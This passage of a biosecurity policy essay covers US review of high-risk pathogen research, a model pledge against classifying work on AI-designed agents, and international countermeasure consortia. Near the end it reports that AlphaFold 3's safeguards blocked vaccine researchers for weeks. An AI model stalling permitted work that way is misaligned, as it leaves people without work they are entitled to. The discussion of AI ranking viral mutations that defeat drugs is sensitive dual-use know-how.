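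On paper, the body's authority covers government laboratories and government-owned laboratories run by contractors, such as NBACC. These include the places whose work other states find most suspicious.

The policy is less clear about classified research. It neither exempts such research nor explains how reviewers would see it, and it does not mention clearances, although intelligence and defense agencies must have a chance to share information with the body. The guidance that each agency writes may settle the matter, and the president's staff has the final say over that guidance. A department could probably argue either that the policy covers its secret projects or that it was never meant to, depending on whether it wanted them reviewed.

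Agency heads can request a faster review, lasting no more than 30 days, if a project is critical to national security. They must first consult the president's science and national security advisers, and the project's potential benefits must exceed its risks, although judging this is much of the reviewers' job. The same process is available for declared health and agricultural emergencies. Thirty days may be enough to review a well-prepared proposal, but agencies could nearly always claim that threat characterization is critical to national security, and the exception might become the normal procedure.

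A more basic limitation is that the body judges how dangerous a project is, not what it is for. A weapons program that used an unmodified agent could fall outside the definitions, while a purely defensive test of a modified strain might lose its funding, although agencies are supposed to weigh a project's value for countermeasures. The funding ban may reassure other states more than the review does, because the ban comes closer to the restraint that Tucker wanted.

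The body must report its recommendations to the public every year, leaving out anything that might compromise national security. This may be an improvement on the earlier 2024 policy. When the government issued that policy, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told *The New York Times* that it was clearer than the old rules, but that "the transparency is far from transparent," because the public would get no detailed information about the research under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

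Enforcement depends heavily on scientists identifying their own qualifying work. The body may audit anywhere from none to 25% of their statements that a project does not qualify. At the maximum rate, a laboratory that made four false statements in a year would have about a 68% chance of having at least one audited. Violators may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, which would be a serious threat to a university. The effect on a defense laboratory is less clear, because the government would be cutting off work it had ordered.

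The White House policy on high-risk life sciences research gives AI little attention. It prohibits purely in silico research, including the design of new agents, only when the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House science office will convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, which is very different from reviewing a particular ministry's projects.

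Scientists disagree about how strict the policy will be in practice. Lipsitch, who has long favored tighter controls, thinks it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins says she believes the policy is meant to discourage research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the policy would impede work needed for future outbreaks.

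Agencies had 90 days to set up the body. The deadline was October 18, 2026, or October 26 if counted from the policy's publication, as *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) does. By early December the government appeared to have published neither a charter nor a list of members, so outsiders could not tell whether the body had begun work. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) had promised a "public-facing" body in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy itself requires the body to provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but it doesn't specify who receives the names.

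Research that agencies had already flagged stays suspended until both the review body and the agencies' guidance are in place, so a delay in either can prolong the suspension. Different parts of the policy set different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (November 17, 2026) and 180 days (January 16, 2027).

The body may not last, either. The 2026 policy replaced the 2024 policy and the rules issued in 2012, 2014 and 2017. A foreign government has little reason to rely on a reviewer that the next president could abolish with a new memorandum. The *Risky Research Review Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Rand Paul, would instead create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* also includes independent federal review among its options.

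### One project under five systems

In an invented example, a defense ministry asks a military laboratory in January whether a licensed antiviral drug would still work if a certain virus changed. The ministry classifies the project from the start. In February the laboratory's staff have an AI model propose and rank changes that might defeat the drug. In April they make single viral proteins and test the drug on them. In September they ask to make live virus with the highest-ranked changes.

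| System | Computer design, February | Harmless proteins, April | Live virus, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security compliance group | Reviews before work starts | Reviews before work starts | Reviews before work starts |
| NSABB | Does not see it | Does not see it | Does not see it |
| Canadian committee | May learn of it at the next visit | May learn of it at the next visit | May learn of it after the virus exists |
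| WHO committee | No role | No role | Reviews the proposal, but only if the virus is smallpox |
| US review body of 2026 | No role | Probably no role | Reviews it if the agency treats classified work as covered and does not refuse funding first |

The proteins probably fall outside the 2026 policy because its definition of a biological agent includes parts of a microbe only if they can cause harm. The Defense Department's group would ask the same legal question as the Homeland Security group.

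The new American body would first hear of the project in September, seven months after the model produced its list. Even if the reviewers object and the agency refuses to fund the live virus, the laboratory will still have a ranked list of ways to defeat a licensed drug. Nobody outside the ministry will have asked why the laboratory wanted the list, who can read it or whether the drug's manufacturer knows. For an attacker, the list might be the most useful thing the project produced. A foreign government that heard about it would be alarmed whether or not anyone had made the virus.

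The Homeland Security group would have reviewed the project before the model ran, but would have kept its findings inside the department. The Canadian committee would have published its findings, possibly a year late. A government could combine the two approaches by having outsiders review the project in January and report publicly.

### Building a stronger reviewer

Review of AI-enabled work should start when scientists plan to ask a model for changes that would make an agent more harmful or help it get past a countermeasure, because waiting until they plan to make something is too late. Officials would use the same test to decide which projects need their own entry in a published research agenda, so they would have to apply it only once.

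Reviewers could approve a written plan that names the agents and properties the team may study, who may see the output and when the team must stop. They can't approve every question a scientist types into a model, because if an afternoon's computation needed a 90-day review, the research would stop or, more likely, people would avoid calling it research. The computer would keep a log, and the reviewers could check samples of it. The team would need a second approval before making anything in a laboratory, and a third if a result turned out much more dangerous than the plan allowed for. The American policy has a useful rule for such results, which requires scientists whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research to halt at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

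The reviewers should also see how the ministry chooses its research questions. Okutani explains that the Homeland Security risk assessments help determine which research the department does. The 2006 assessment included a single enhanced agent as a test, and the department planned to add more, including agents that someone might synthesize from scratch. Each hypothetical agent in such an assessment can become a reason for an experiment, so reviewers who see only the experiments come in after the ministry has decided which threats to worry about.

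Seven members would probably be enough to cover the necessary subjects, which include virology, laboratory safety, intelligence, drug development, machine learning and arms control law. The 2026 policy lists more than a dozen fields for its review body, from cybersecurity to ethics. It doesn't list machine learning or arms control law, though the body may add other fields. Without an arms control lawyer, a panel could easily approve a delivery device because it is safe to build, without realizing that it is illegal to own.

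Scientific societies could nominate candidates, as in Canada, and the legislature could choose among them for single fixed terms, so that reviewers don't have to please the ministry to be reappointed. People with recent contracts from the program should not serve, though this rules out many experienced candidates. The research company Battelle, for example, rebuilt the Soviet bomblet for the CIA, completed the first Homeland Security risk assessment, and later won the contract to run NBACC. This isn't necessarily improper, but Battelle's scientists could hardly review NBACC independently, and few other organizations have comparable experience.

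An agency other than the one under review should issue the board members' security clearances, within a fixed time and with a right of appeal. Otherwise a ministry could keep out a critic by never finishing the paperwork. It could also leave seats empty. NSABB has shrunk to five listed members out of a possible 25. The rules should therefore bar any listed project from starting without a review, so that a ministry that wants its research approved has a reason to keep the board running.

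The case for letting reviewers stop a project is strong, but a government is unlikely to give unelected scientists the final decision during a crisis. A workable compromise would make their refusal binding unless the head of government overrules it in writing and sends the reasons to the legislature's intelligence committee. Tucker would have required the president's authorization for certain experiments anyway. An official who has to ask a president to approve work on a particular virus will probably want a stronger justification than curiosity. In an emergency, the reviewers could answer within days and complete a fuller review while the work continued.

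Each year the board should publish its members' names, the number of projects it reviewed, changed and refused, and the number of times the head of government overruled it. It should also state whether it saw everything it asked to see. That statement may be the most valuable line in the report, because readers would notice if it were missing one year, even if the members could not explain why. These figures would rarely expose a weakness, but they might in a very small program, where a single refusal soon after the ministry announced a drug study could suggest that the drug had failed. Such a program could publish combined totals for several years instead.

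The board needs staff to do this work. A board supported by a fifth of one employee's time cannot inspect model logs or visit laboratories, and would have to rely on what the ministry told it.

### Whether outsiders would leak

Officials may object to independent review because each reviewer is another person who could reveal a secret. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government expected NBACC to employ about 120 people, more than 95% of whom would need top-secret clearances. Seven reviewers would therefore increase the number of cleared people by only about 6%.

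Reviewers would also have less to steal than laboratory staff, because a review board handles documents and never needs a sample. Tucker feared trusted insiders, who could carry a culture out of a laboratory in a small vial. He suspected that an insider sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and in 2008 the FBI attributed them to a scientist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick.

The objection is stronger when it concerns what a single person could reveal. A laboratory scientist may know one or two projects well, but a reviewer would learn about all of them, including which countermeasures failed. To reduce this risk, members could read the most sensitive results in a secure room and take no copies, and the board could assign those results to two or three of its seven members. The others would then have to rely on their colleagues' assessment.

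Secrecy without review can itself lead to leaks, as the 2001 newspaper report showed. A scientist with doubts about a project is less likely to call a reporter if a cleared board will listen and can act.

### Whether cleared reviewers are independent

The opposite objection is that reviewers with security clearances aren't outsiders. Most people who hold clearances and understand dangerous pathogens have worked for the programs they would review. They know the staff, share their assumptions and may hope to work there again. Rules on contracts and terms of office address conflicts of interest over money and jobs, but they can't remove shared assumptions. Giving some seats to people who have never held a clearance would help more, though they would take longer to start.

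The Congressional Research Service considered the more radical option of using a local biosafety committee with members from the community around Fort Detrick. Under NIH rules, such committees already include local residents when they oversee genetic engineering. The Service noted that a local committee might be difficult to use for classified work. Residents would also be better judges of whether a laboratory was safe than of whether its purpose was defensive, so they could add to a board but not replace it.

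Reviewers make a deception harder to maintain, so they can be useful even though a rival state will rightly discount the word of another country's cleared scientists. Suppose a government is hiding a weapons program, and each of seven reviewers has a 10% chance of discovering and exposing it in any year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is about 52% a year. If the government picked all seven for their discretion, their chances are neither independent nor as high as 10%, and seven reviewers may be little more likely than one to expose the program. A foreign analyst deciding how much weight to give a favorable report would therefore learn more from how the reviewers were chosen than from the report's conclusions.

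## Writing a pledge not to classify work on AI-designed agents

Independent reviewers can reassure other states about secret research only if those states trust the reviewers. A government could also keep less of the research secret by pledging not to classify work on AI-designed agents, including designs that nobody has made.

Foreign governments could read this pledge as a promise not to make AI-designed agents, not to hide work on them, or not to classify the findings of that work. A government that meant only to release its findings, but seemed to have promised not to make such agents, would soon be accused of lying.

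### Making, hiding and classifying

Defenders who promise not to make AI-designed agents give up some knowledge. Scientists could still ask a model which changes might defeat a vaccine, and could test harmless fragments, but they could not confirm the answer with a live virus. Tucker thought that defenders would lose little, because they are poor at guessing what an enemy will build. Petro and Carus, who wanted measurements instead of guesses, would expect them to lose more.

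Pledging not to classify the work usually does less harm than classifying it. The pledge has drawbacks, because rivals learn which kinds of agent worry the government, and its intelligence agencies can no longer study an enemy's weapon without the enemy finding out. But if the United States had kept such a pledge in the 1990s, the newspaper report of September 2001 would have had little to reveal.

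The promise not to classify results carries the most security risk, because the results include which defenses fail. It also adds the least reassurance, because a foreign government already has most of what it needs to judge a project's purpose if it knows that the project exists, who pays for it, what it is meant to do and whether anyone has made the agent.

A promise not to classify results also does not require anyone to publish them. A drug company's trade secrets are unclassified, and so are the sensitive data from the Microsoft-led study of DNA screening, which only vetted researchers can see.

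### What American governments have promised before

In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced offensive biological weapons. Tucker credits the decision with prompting the negotiations that produced the BWC. This is the best evidence that one government's promise can influence others, although the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

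Nixon's decision also shows how easily people misremember a promise. The memorandum implementing the decision allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents needed for defense but did not specify which research that included. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) points out that by 2002 the Defense Department was telling the public that the United States had ended "all offensive biological research" in 1969.

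The closest precedent for openness about results is the roughly two decades after the United States ratified the BWC, when it conducted unclassified threat studies and reported to Congress every year. This record shows that a large program can study threats openly, but the program may not have published every weakness it found, because Tucker does not say whether officials ever classified individual results. Nobody had pledged to maintain this openness, so officials who wanted secrecy in the late 1990s could begin secret studies without telling Congress. If there had been a public pledge, they would have had to withdraw it or break it.

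In 1989 the United States came close to promising not to make new agents. A court case had forced a review of the military's biodefense research, and the resulting decision stated that the program did not "attempt to develop new pathogenic organisms for any use." That wording would rule out making an AI-designed virus even to test a vaccine. But when an arms control group cited the Defense Department's 1989 environmental review against the Department of Homeland Security's plans for a new laboratory in 2004, Homeland Security replied that such documents had been "superseded."

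The same department wrote in a budget request that the BWC prohibits "offensive biological weapons." The treaty does not use the word "offensive," and Leitenberg objected that adding it implied defensive biological weapons were legal. Anyone drafting a pledge should expect officials to read it this closely and name every department it binds.

Also in 2004, Tucker proposed a pledge not to make more harmful microbes for threat assessment, with rare exceptions. He relied on insiders to enforce it. The government would have scientists sign a code of conduct, modeled on the Hippocratic oath, that required them to report violations, and would protect those who did. It would invest in the ability to identify a new agent and produce a drug against it within weeks or months, instead of making hypothetical agents.

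No government appears to have pledged not to classify work on AI-designed agents. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, touches on two ideas behind such a pledge, mutual restraint and less secrecy, but doesn't present either as a way to reassure rivals. It cites the existing ban on biological weapons as a case where "cooperative mutual restraint" serves American interests, and it tells agencies to roll back over-classification because too much secrecy keeps experts from contributing to national security research.

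### How the pledge would fit American secrecy law

American officials classify information under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still defines the rules, according to the director of ISOO, the federal office that oversees classification, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security that the official can describe, and only if it belongs to one of eight categories. Work on AI-designed agents could qualify under at least three of them: scientific matters relating to national security, vulnerabilities of systems or plans, and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

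The order permits officials to classify such work but does not generally require it, and it bars them from classifying anything if there is significant doubt about the need. A president could therefore make the pledge without a new law. Information from a foreign government is an exception. It must keep at least equivalent protection, so a president could not use the pledge to release a partner's secrets.

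The order's limit on classifying basic science would add little. It protects only basic research information "not clearly related to the national security," such as a university study of how proteins fold, and biodefense is related to national security almost by definition.

Officials also may not classify information to conceal a violation of the law or to avoid embarrassment. This rule does little to prevent illegal weapons research when the officials in charge think the research is legal. In Leitenberg's account, the CIA told an outside advisory group about Clear Vision, its project to rebuild a Soviet bomblet. The biologist Joshua Lederberg warned that the project raised questions of treaty compliance and would look like an offensive weapons program if it became public. The project went ahead in secret after a National Security Council review, despite an objection from the State Department's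 legal adviser.

Putting a pledge into practice would take more than a presidential speech. Every agency would have to rewrite its classification guides, because many of the people who mark documents as classified follow these guides rather than making the decision themselves. The pledge would also have to close two loopholes. Under the order, an agency can sometimes classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. It can also classify a document after a member of the public has asked for it, if a senior official takes part in the decision.

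University research has a second protection, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189. Officials then feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American science for military use, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that open university research contributed only slightly to the problem. The directive therefore says that the products of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government is supposed to use only classification, unless a statute provides otherwise.

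The Defense Department has repeatedly endorsed this policy. The Federation of American Scientists reported on a 2010 memorandum in which a senior official called classification "the only appropriate mechanism." According to COGR, an association of research universities, department guidance released in August 2025 presumes that all the department's basic research, and its applied research on university campuses, is fundamental. The presumption does not cover applied work in military laboratories, where much threat characterization takes place.

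NSDD-189 is still in force, but its premise that openness is an advantage is under pressure, according to *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), advice to universities from the law firm Mayer Brown. Most of the new rules concern foreign, particularly Chinese, partners and funding rather than the secrecy of results. In January 2026 the Department of War added protections against foreign influence and theft, which it announced in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.

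Under the 1985 directive, classification is the only proper way to withhold a dangerous result from federally funded university research. A government that pledged not to classify such results would have no proper way to withhold them, and officials would be tempted to use improper ones. The Congressional Research Service's *“Sensitive But Unclassified” Information and Other Controls* describes the methods that spread after September 2001, including "sensitive but unclassified" labels, restrictive contract clauses and visa controls.

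Those substitutes can be worse than classification. A classified document normally has to show who classified it, why, and when the secrecy ends. The default limit is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, though neither applies to "key design concepts" of weapons of mass destruction, which might include the sequence of an AI-designed agent. People with access can challenge the decision and appeal to a panel whose rulings only the president can overturn. The panel is slow, with more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. But a label with no end date and no appeal would be even worse, so a pledge that prohibited only classification could make a program more secretive.

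### A model text

The following text promises openness about the existence of the work and allows limited secrecy about results:

1. The government will reveal the existence, purpose and sponsor of every project on AI-designed agents that it runs, pays for or requests, and whether the project includes making an agent. This applies to intelligence agencies, contractors and tests of AI models.
2. An agent is AI-designed if an AI model generated its sequence or altered properties, or selected them from a list of possibilities, whether or not anyone has made the agent. Forms already found in nature do not count.
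3. The government will not classify the results, or restrict them in any other way, except for details that would help someone make an agent or defeat a countermeasure.
4. Each restriction will end when the danger has passed, and after three years at most unless the independent review board extends it. Every year the government will publish the number of restrictions and the kinds of harm they are meant to prevent.
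5. If revealing a project would expose an intelligence source, the head of government may delay revealing it for three years at a time, after informing the review board. The government will publish the number of delays each year.
6. The government will not punish anyone for reporting a suspected breach to the review board.

A government that wanted to go further could add Tucker's renunciation as a seventh paragraph. Without it, the pledge allows a laboratory to make an AI-designed virus as long as the government discloses it.

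| Case | What the government must reveal | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A design that nobody makes | The project, and that it includes no laboratory production | The design |
| A design made to test a vaccine | The project, and that scientists are making the agent | The method, and any result that would help an attacker |
| A natural virus whose mutations a model ranked | Nothing, if the resulting forms already exist in nature; otherwise the project | The ranked list |
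| An agent obtained by spying on another state | The project, possibly years later | Its existence during the delay, and details covered by paragraph 3 |
| A result showing that a vaccine in use fails | The project at once, and the result later | The result, until the vaccine is repaired or the time limit expires |

The pledge clearly covers a design that nobody makes, but only because paragraph 2 includes designs that exist as files. A pledge about agents that the government "produces" would leave out such designs, which are the part of the work that outsiders are least likely to see.

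The text works less well for the vaccine test, because other states would learn that a government laboratory was making a virus designed to escape a vaccine. Some would be alarmed, though they would be more alarmed to learn it from a newspaper.

The ranked mutations are the hardest case for the definition. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), biological design tools can both design new proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism. A protein 1,000 amino acids long has 19,000 possible single substitutions, which a scientist can list with a few lines of ordinary code. If a model then picks the ten most likely to defeat a vaccine, it has done the important part of the design. If the definition left out this kind of prediction, any laboratory could use it to avoid the pledge. Counting every ranking would cover health agencies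 that rank circulating flu strains to choose next year's vaccine, but the exemption for forms already found in nature excludes that work.

When defenders obtain an agent by spying, they may not know whether the other state used AI to design it. The safest rule is to treat the agent as AI-designed unless they can rule that out. Announcing the project could also reveal to the other state that it has a spy in its laboratory, which is why paragraph 5 allows a delay. The executive order sets no fixed time limit on the classification of information that would identify a human source, and intelligence agencies would probably refuse a pledge that set one.

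This is the exception that a dishonest government would abuse. But stolen biological agents should be rare, so a government that reported six delays in one year would need to explain them. The case for a delay would have been weak for Project Jefferson, because Russia had refused to share a modified anthrax strain with the United States and so already knew of American interest in it.

When a vaccine in use fails, the government can withhold the result from the public but has to give it to the manufacturer. Restricting the result without classifying it may help, because the company's scientists would not need security clearances to start repairing the vaccine. If nobody can repair the vaccine, the restriction still expires after three years unless the review board renews it. The board would probably renew it, and should, as long as publication would mainly help attackers.

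### Whether the pledge would reassure anyone

The argument that such a pledge would reassure other states depends on several premises, and some are much stronger than others.

It is doubtful that a government with an offensive program would be less likely to make the pledge, because it would face no immediate penalty for signing dishonestly. Even if it were slightly less likely to sign, the pledge would tell a rival little. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 20 offensive and 80 defensive programs, half of the governments with defensive programs sign and 40% of those with offensive programs do too. There would be 40 honest signers and eight dishonest ones, so a signature would lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the signer's program is offensive only from 20% to 17%.

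A stronger premise is that the pledge would make secret work more likely to be exposed. At present, a scientist who sees a classified file on a modified virus has little reason to object, because secrecy is normal and the work may be a legitimate defensive study. To conclude that something is wrong, the scientist has to judge the program's intent. Under the pledge, the scientist would only have to notice that the project is missing from the public list. A junior employee could do that without knowing treaty law, and paragraph 6 provides somewhere to report it.

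The effect could be large in a big program. Suppose a hidden project has 30 staff, each with a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is 26%. If the pledge raises each person's chance to 3%, that rises to 60%. After a year, about three of the eight dishonest signers would remain undiscovered, and the rival would put the chance that any signer without a scandal was dishonest at about 7%.

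AI weakens this part of the argument because it allows smaller teams. With three people instead of 30, the chance of exposure under the pledge is only about 9% a year, and the rival's estimate after a year without exposure would still be 15%. The pledge is therefore most convincing for laboratory work, which needs more people, and least convincing for design on computers. The numbers are invented, and the true chances of exposure could be much lower because a government hiding a weapons program would choose its staff for loyalty.

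The argument also depends on other governments noticing the silence and giving it some weight. They would have little reason to if the pledge was vague or if nobody published the list of projects it covered, because an insider would then have nothing to compare a secret file with.

Nobody can verify that a government is keeping the pledge, because no number of documents can prove that it has hidden nothing. This limits how far the pledge can lower suspicion. The pledge still has some value because a single document can prove a breach. A government that secretly breaks it risks being caught by insiders, a risk it would not face if it had promised nothing.

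### Moving the work to contractors and companies

A pledge that binds only government laboratories could push secret work elsewhere. The CIA, for example, hired the contractor Battelle to rebuild the Soviet bomblet. The executive order already covers information "produced by or for" the government. The model text similarly covers any project that the government pays for or requests, so a contractor's secret study would break the pledge as clearly as an agency's own.

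The pledge needs to name intelligence agencies for the same reason. Leitenberg cites reports that a 2004 directive ordered them to study which modified microbes terrorists might be working on. He thought other agencies could do any necessary research, and that putting it under intelligence agencies would guarantee it had no independent oversight.

The pledge is harder to extend to companies that spend their own money. An AI developer might test its model, discover that it can design a dangerous agent and keep the finding as a trade secret. The government has neither paid for this work nor asked for it, so the pledge does not apply. Officials could abuse this gap by hinting that they would welcome a private briefing. But a rule that made every such briefing public might discourage companies from giving warnings that the government needs. A reasonable compromise would let companies report in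 confidence and apply the pledge as soon as the government asks for further work.

### Publishing weaknesses

The strictest pledge would require a government to publish every result, including failures of vaccines that soldiers and civilians depend on. Leitenberg's account of how threat research spreads gives a good reason to avoid this, because publishing everything would add to the literature that future groups could search. He thought the steady growth of published science on the subject was a greater danger than leaks. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda searched decades-old professional literature, as did the Soviet program in the 1950s and 1960s and Iraq's in the 1980s.

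The exception in paragraph 3 avoids most of this harm, but it could let officials withhold nearly everything without breaking the pledge, because almost any important result about an AI-designed agent could help somebody make an agent or defeat a countermeasure. The main limits on officials are the three-year deadline and the review board, and without an independent board, paragraph 3 would commit them to very little.

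A government that has no such board, or does not trust one with its secrets, would do better to drop the promise about results and promise only to reveal that the work exists. This pledge would be smaller than its supporters want, but it would expose few weaknesses, and other governments would be less likely to mistake it for a promise to publish everything.

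## Pooling countermeasure research in international consortia

When a government pledges openness and lists its projects, other governments have to take the list on trust. It can go further by bringing foreign scientists into some of the projects. In an international consortium, several countries jointly fund countermeasure research, share the results, and often have their staff work in the same laboratories or on the same computer systems.

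### Why joint work might reassure

Partners in a joint project see the work from the inside. A foreign scientist who works in a laboratory for two years learns much more than an afternoon visitor, including who the staff are, how they handle disappointing results and which rooms are always locked. If the partners also share the costs, their auditors can ask how the money was spent.

Joining a consortium is still weak evidence of good intentions, because countries have other reasons to join. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, write that there is often no market for drugs against pandemic diseases between pandemics, so companies hesitate to spend the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop them. A government with an offensive program would have as much reason as any other to share that cost. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 20 offensive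 and 80 defensive programs, half of the offensive ones and 70% of the defensive ones would join. Membership would then lower a rival's estimate of the chance that a member's program is offensive from 20% to only about 15%.

Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from what partners see after they join, but they see only the joint project. A country could run a legitimate antiviral program with foreign partners in one city and a secret weapons program in another.

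Research on broad-spectrum countermeasures is more clearly defensive than research on a vaccine against a single rare agent, which an attacker might want so that it could protect its own troops first. Tucker called broad-spectrum countermeasures "unequivocally defensive," but that is too strong. A drug that stopped most viruses would protect an attacker's troops whichever virus the attacker chose, and a country that had the drug when its rivals did not would face less risk from launching a biological attack. Pooling largely removes this worry if the rivals get the drug too, which is a better argument for sharing the product than for sharing the research.

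### Choosing the members

Tucker wanted a formal system of joint research that linked the United States, Canada and the European Union, with effective oversight. In 2004 the United States did some joint biodefense research with allies, but only case by case. He listed Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden as countries with advanced programs. Britain has since left the EU, so his design would now need to include it separately.

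Allies are the easiest partners because they already exchange secrets and a leak to one of them does limited harm, but they are also the governments that least need reassurance. A Chinese analyst who reads that Canadian scientists found nothing wrong in an American laboratory will discount the finding, much as foreign analysts discount a country's own cleared reviewers. Tucker's idea still has some merit, because several governments, each with its own parliament and newspapers, would have to stay silent about a violation inside the system.

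Members of a consortium that includes rivals have suspicions worth reducing, but each will hold back whatever might help the others in a war, and intelligence services on every side will see the project as a chance to gather information. Tucker saw Russia as a possible partner because it had many former weapons scientists and collections of strains that complemented American ones. But Russia would not share a genetically modified anthrax strain, and its defense ministry kept Western scientists out of its biodefense laboratories. Tucker did not expect joint research to build much confidence until the two countries had resolved both issues. By then the United States had already planned to copy the anthrax strain in secret, as Project Jefferson, so the lack of cooperation had contributed to one of the projects that most damaged its reputation.

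### Two decades of work with former Soviet laboratories

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. The center, based in Moscow, paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills to other governments or terrorists. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* lists more than 4,500 projects and $1.6 billion in funding, but those totals include work outside biology and outside Russia.

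Projects on hepatitis A and measles vaccines began at Vector, a virology institute in Siberia, after a seminar there in December 1994. The National Academies' *State Research Center of Virology and Biotechnology Vector* reports that Russia was making both vaccines within two years. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA, 2022) says that American biological projects in Russia between 1996 and 2014 also improved safety and security at former Soviet weapons facilities. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) estimates that thousands of Russian scientists and hundreds of Americans took part in joint research. The US government paid nearly all the direct costs at first, and Russian institutions later paid a growing share.

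In August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the ISTC. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* reports that Russian officials had long worried that the center exposed the country to military and commercial espionage. They also considered its mission complete, because most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and Russian science had more money. The last Russian projects ended in December 2014, according to the ISTC, which had moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. DTRA links the end of its biological work in Russia to the invasion of Crimea that year. Since Russia had decided to leave the center more than three years earlier, the invasion probably ended a partnership that was already in decline.

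The programs did well at employing scientists and improving public health, but were less successful at providing reassurance. American scientists came to know institutes such as Vector and could report honestly on them, but their government worried most about the closed military laboratories, which Tucker still listed as an obstacle ten years after the first projects. Because the United States paid most of the costs, Russian security services could easily portray American scientists as spies. A partnership in which each country paid its share and opened a comparable laboratory would have been harder to portray as espionage.

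A government can also use joint work as the basis for an accusation. In 2022, Russia alleged that public health laboratories in Ukraine that received American support were violating the BWC. *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025) notes that Russia invoked the treaty's consultation procedure, which members had used only once before, and then became the first member to file a complaint with the Security Council under the treaty. The United States and Ukraine had documented their partnership publicly for years. The public record did not prevent the accusation, but other governments could check the accusation against it, and several defended the work at the consultation.

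### What members can pool

Pooling has worked best with data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on a public collection of more than 200,000 structures that American and international funders built up over five decades. A countermeasure consortium could pool measurements of which compounds block which viral proteins, but it would have to keep any data on how viruses escape drugs in a separate store.

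A shared AI model could save a lot of time in an outbreak. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), researchers in early 2020 had to wait six weeks after the COVID-19 virus's sequence was released to get the structure of its spike protein, the main target for vaccines. AI can now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours. But a model is harder to control than a laboratory, because a member that leaves the consortium can take a copy with it.

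Members can also divide laboratory work. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research around the world, is doing this in an exercise on H5N1 bird flu, described in its strategy for 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026). A research institute in Houston uses AI to design a flu protein for a vaccine, and the Serum Institute of India makes one vaccine from that design and another from the natural protein. A British public health laboratory tests both vaccines in ferrets, and Britain's medicines regulator checks their potency. Of these tasks, only the ferret tests should require live bird flu virus.

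Clinical trials are less sensitive because they mostly reveal whether a product is safe and effective. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that American regulators accept trials from allies with equally rigorous systems instead of making companies repeat them.

The size and contents of a country's countermeasure stockpile show how many people its government could treat and for which diseases. Between the wars, the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover this kind of information. Consortium members could build a joint reserve while keeping their national stockpiles secret. They should divide the joint reserve among several countries, because a government that holds all of it might refuse to release it in a crisis.

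### Security, ownership and access

A consortium needs common security rules because its members' laws will differ. *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, by Shallcross and Hebbeler, describes the rules CEPI has written for the groups it funds. They cover nine areas, including risk assessment, sensitive data, purchases of synthetic DNA and emergency plans. The groups must also assess whether their work could produce a virus with greater epidemic or pandemic potential.

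CEPI can stop funding a university that breaks the rules, but that threat would have little effect on a government that funds its own research. A consortium of governments would therefore need the right to inspect every laboratory that does joint work, including those of its largest contributor.

CEPI is also developing an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine (PPX). It is meant to rank threats, predict how viruses might mutate, design parts of vaccines and help plan trials. Predicting mutations can produce the same sensitive lists as threat characterization, even when the only goal is to develop a vaccine.

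In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen explain that the engine (PPX) will use managed access, with stricter checks on people who want riskier tools. It will also be federated, which generally means that data stay on their owners' computers while the system works across them. RAND is helping CEPI identify ways someone might misuse the platform. Technical development has just begun, so these protections are still plans.

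Access checks can also slow down the people they are supposed to help. The National Academies report that AlphaFold 3's safeguards initially blocked experts from using it to design an mpox vaccine, and that the researchers waited several weeks for permission. Under its 100 Days Mission, CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. A three-week wait would use up a fifth of that time. A consortium should therefore vet its scientists before an emergency.

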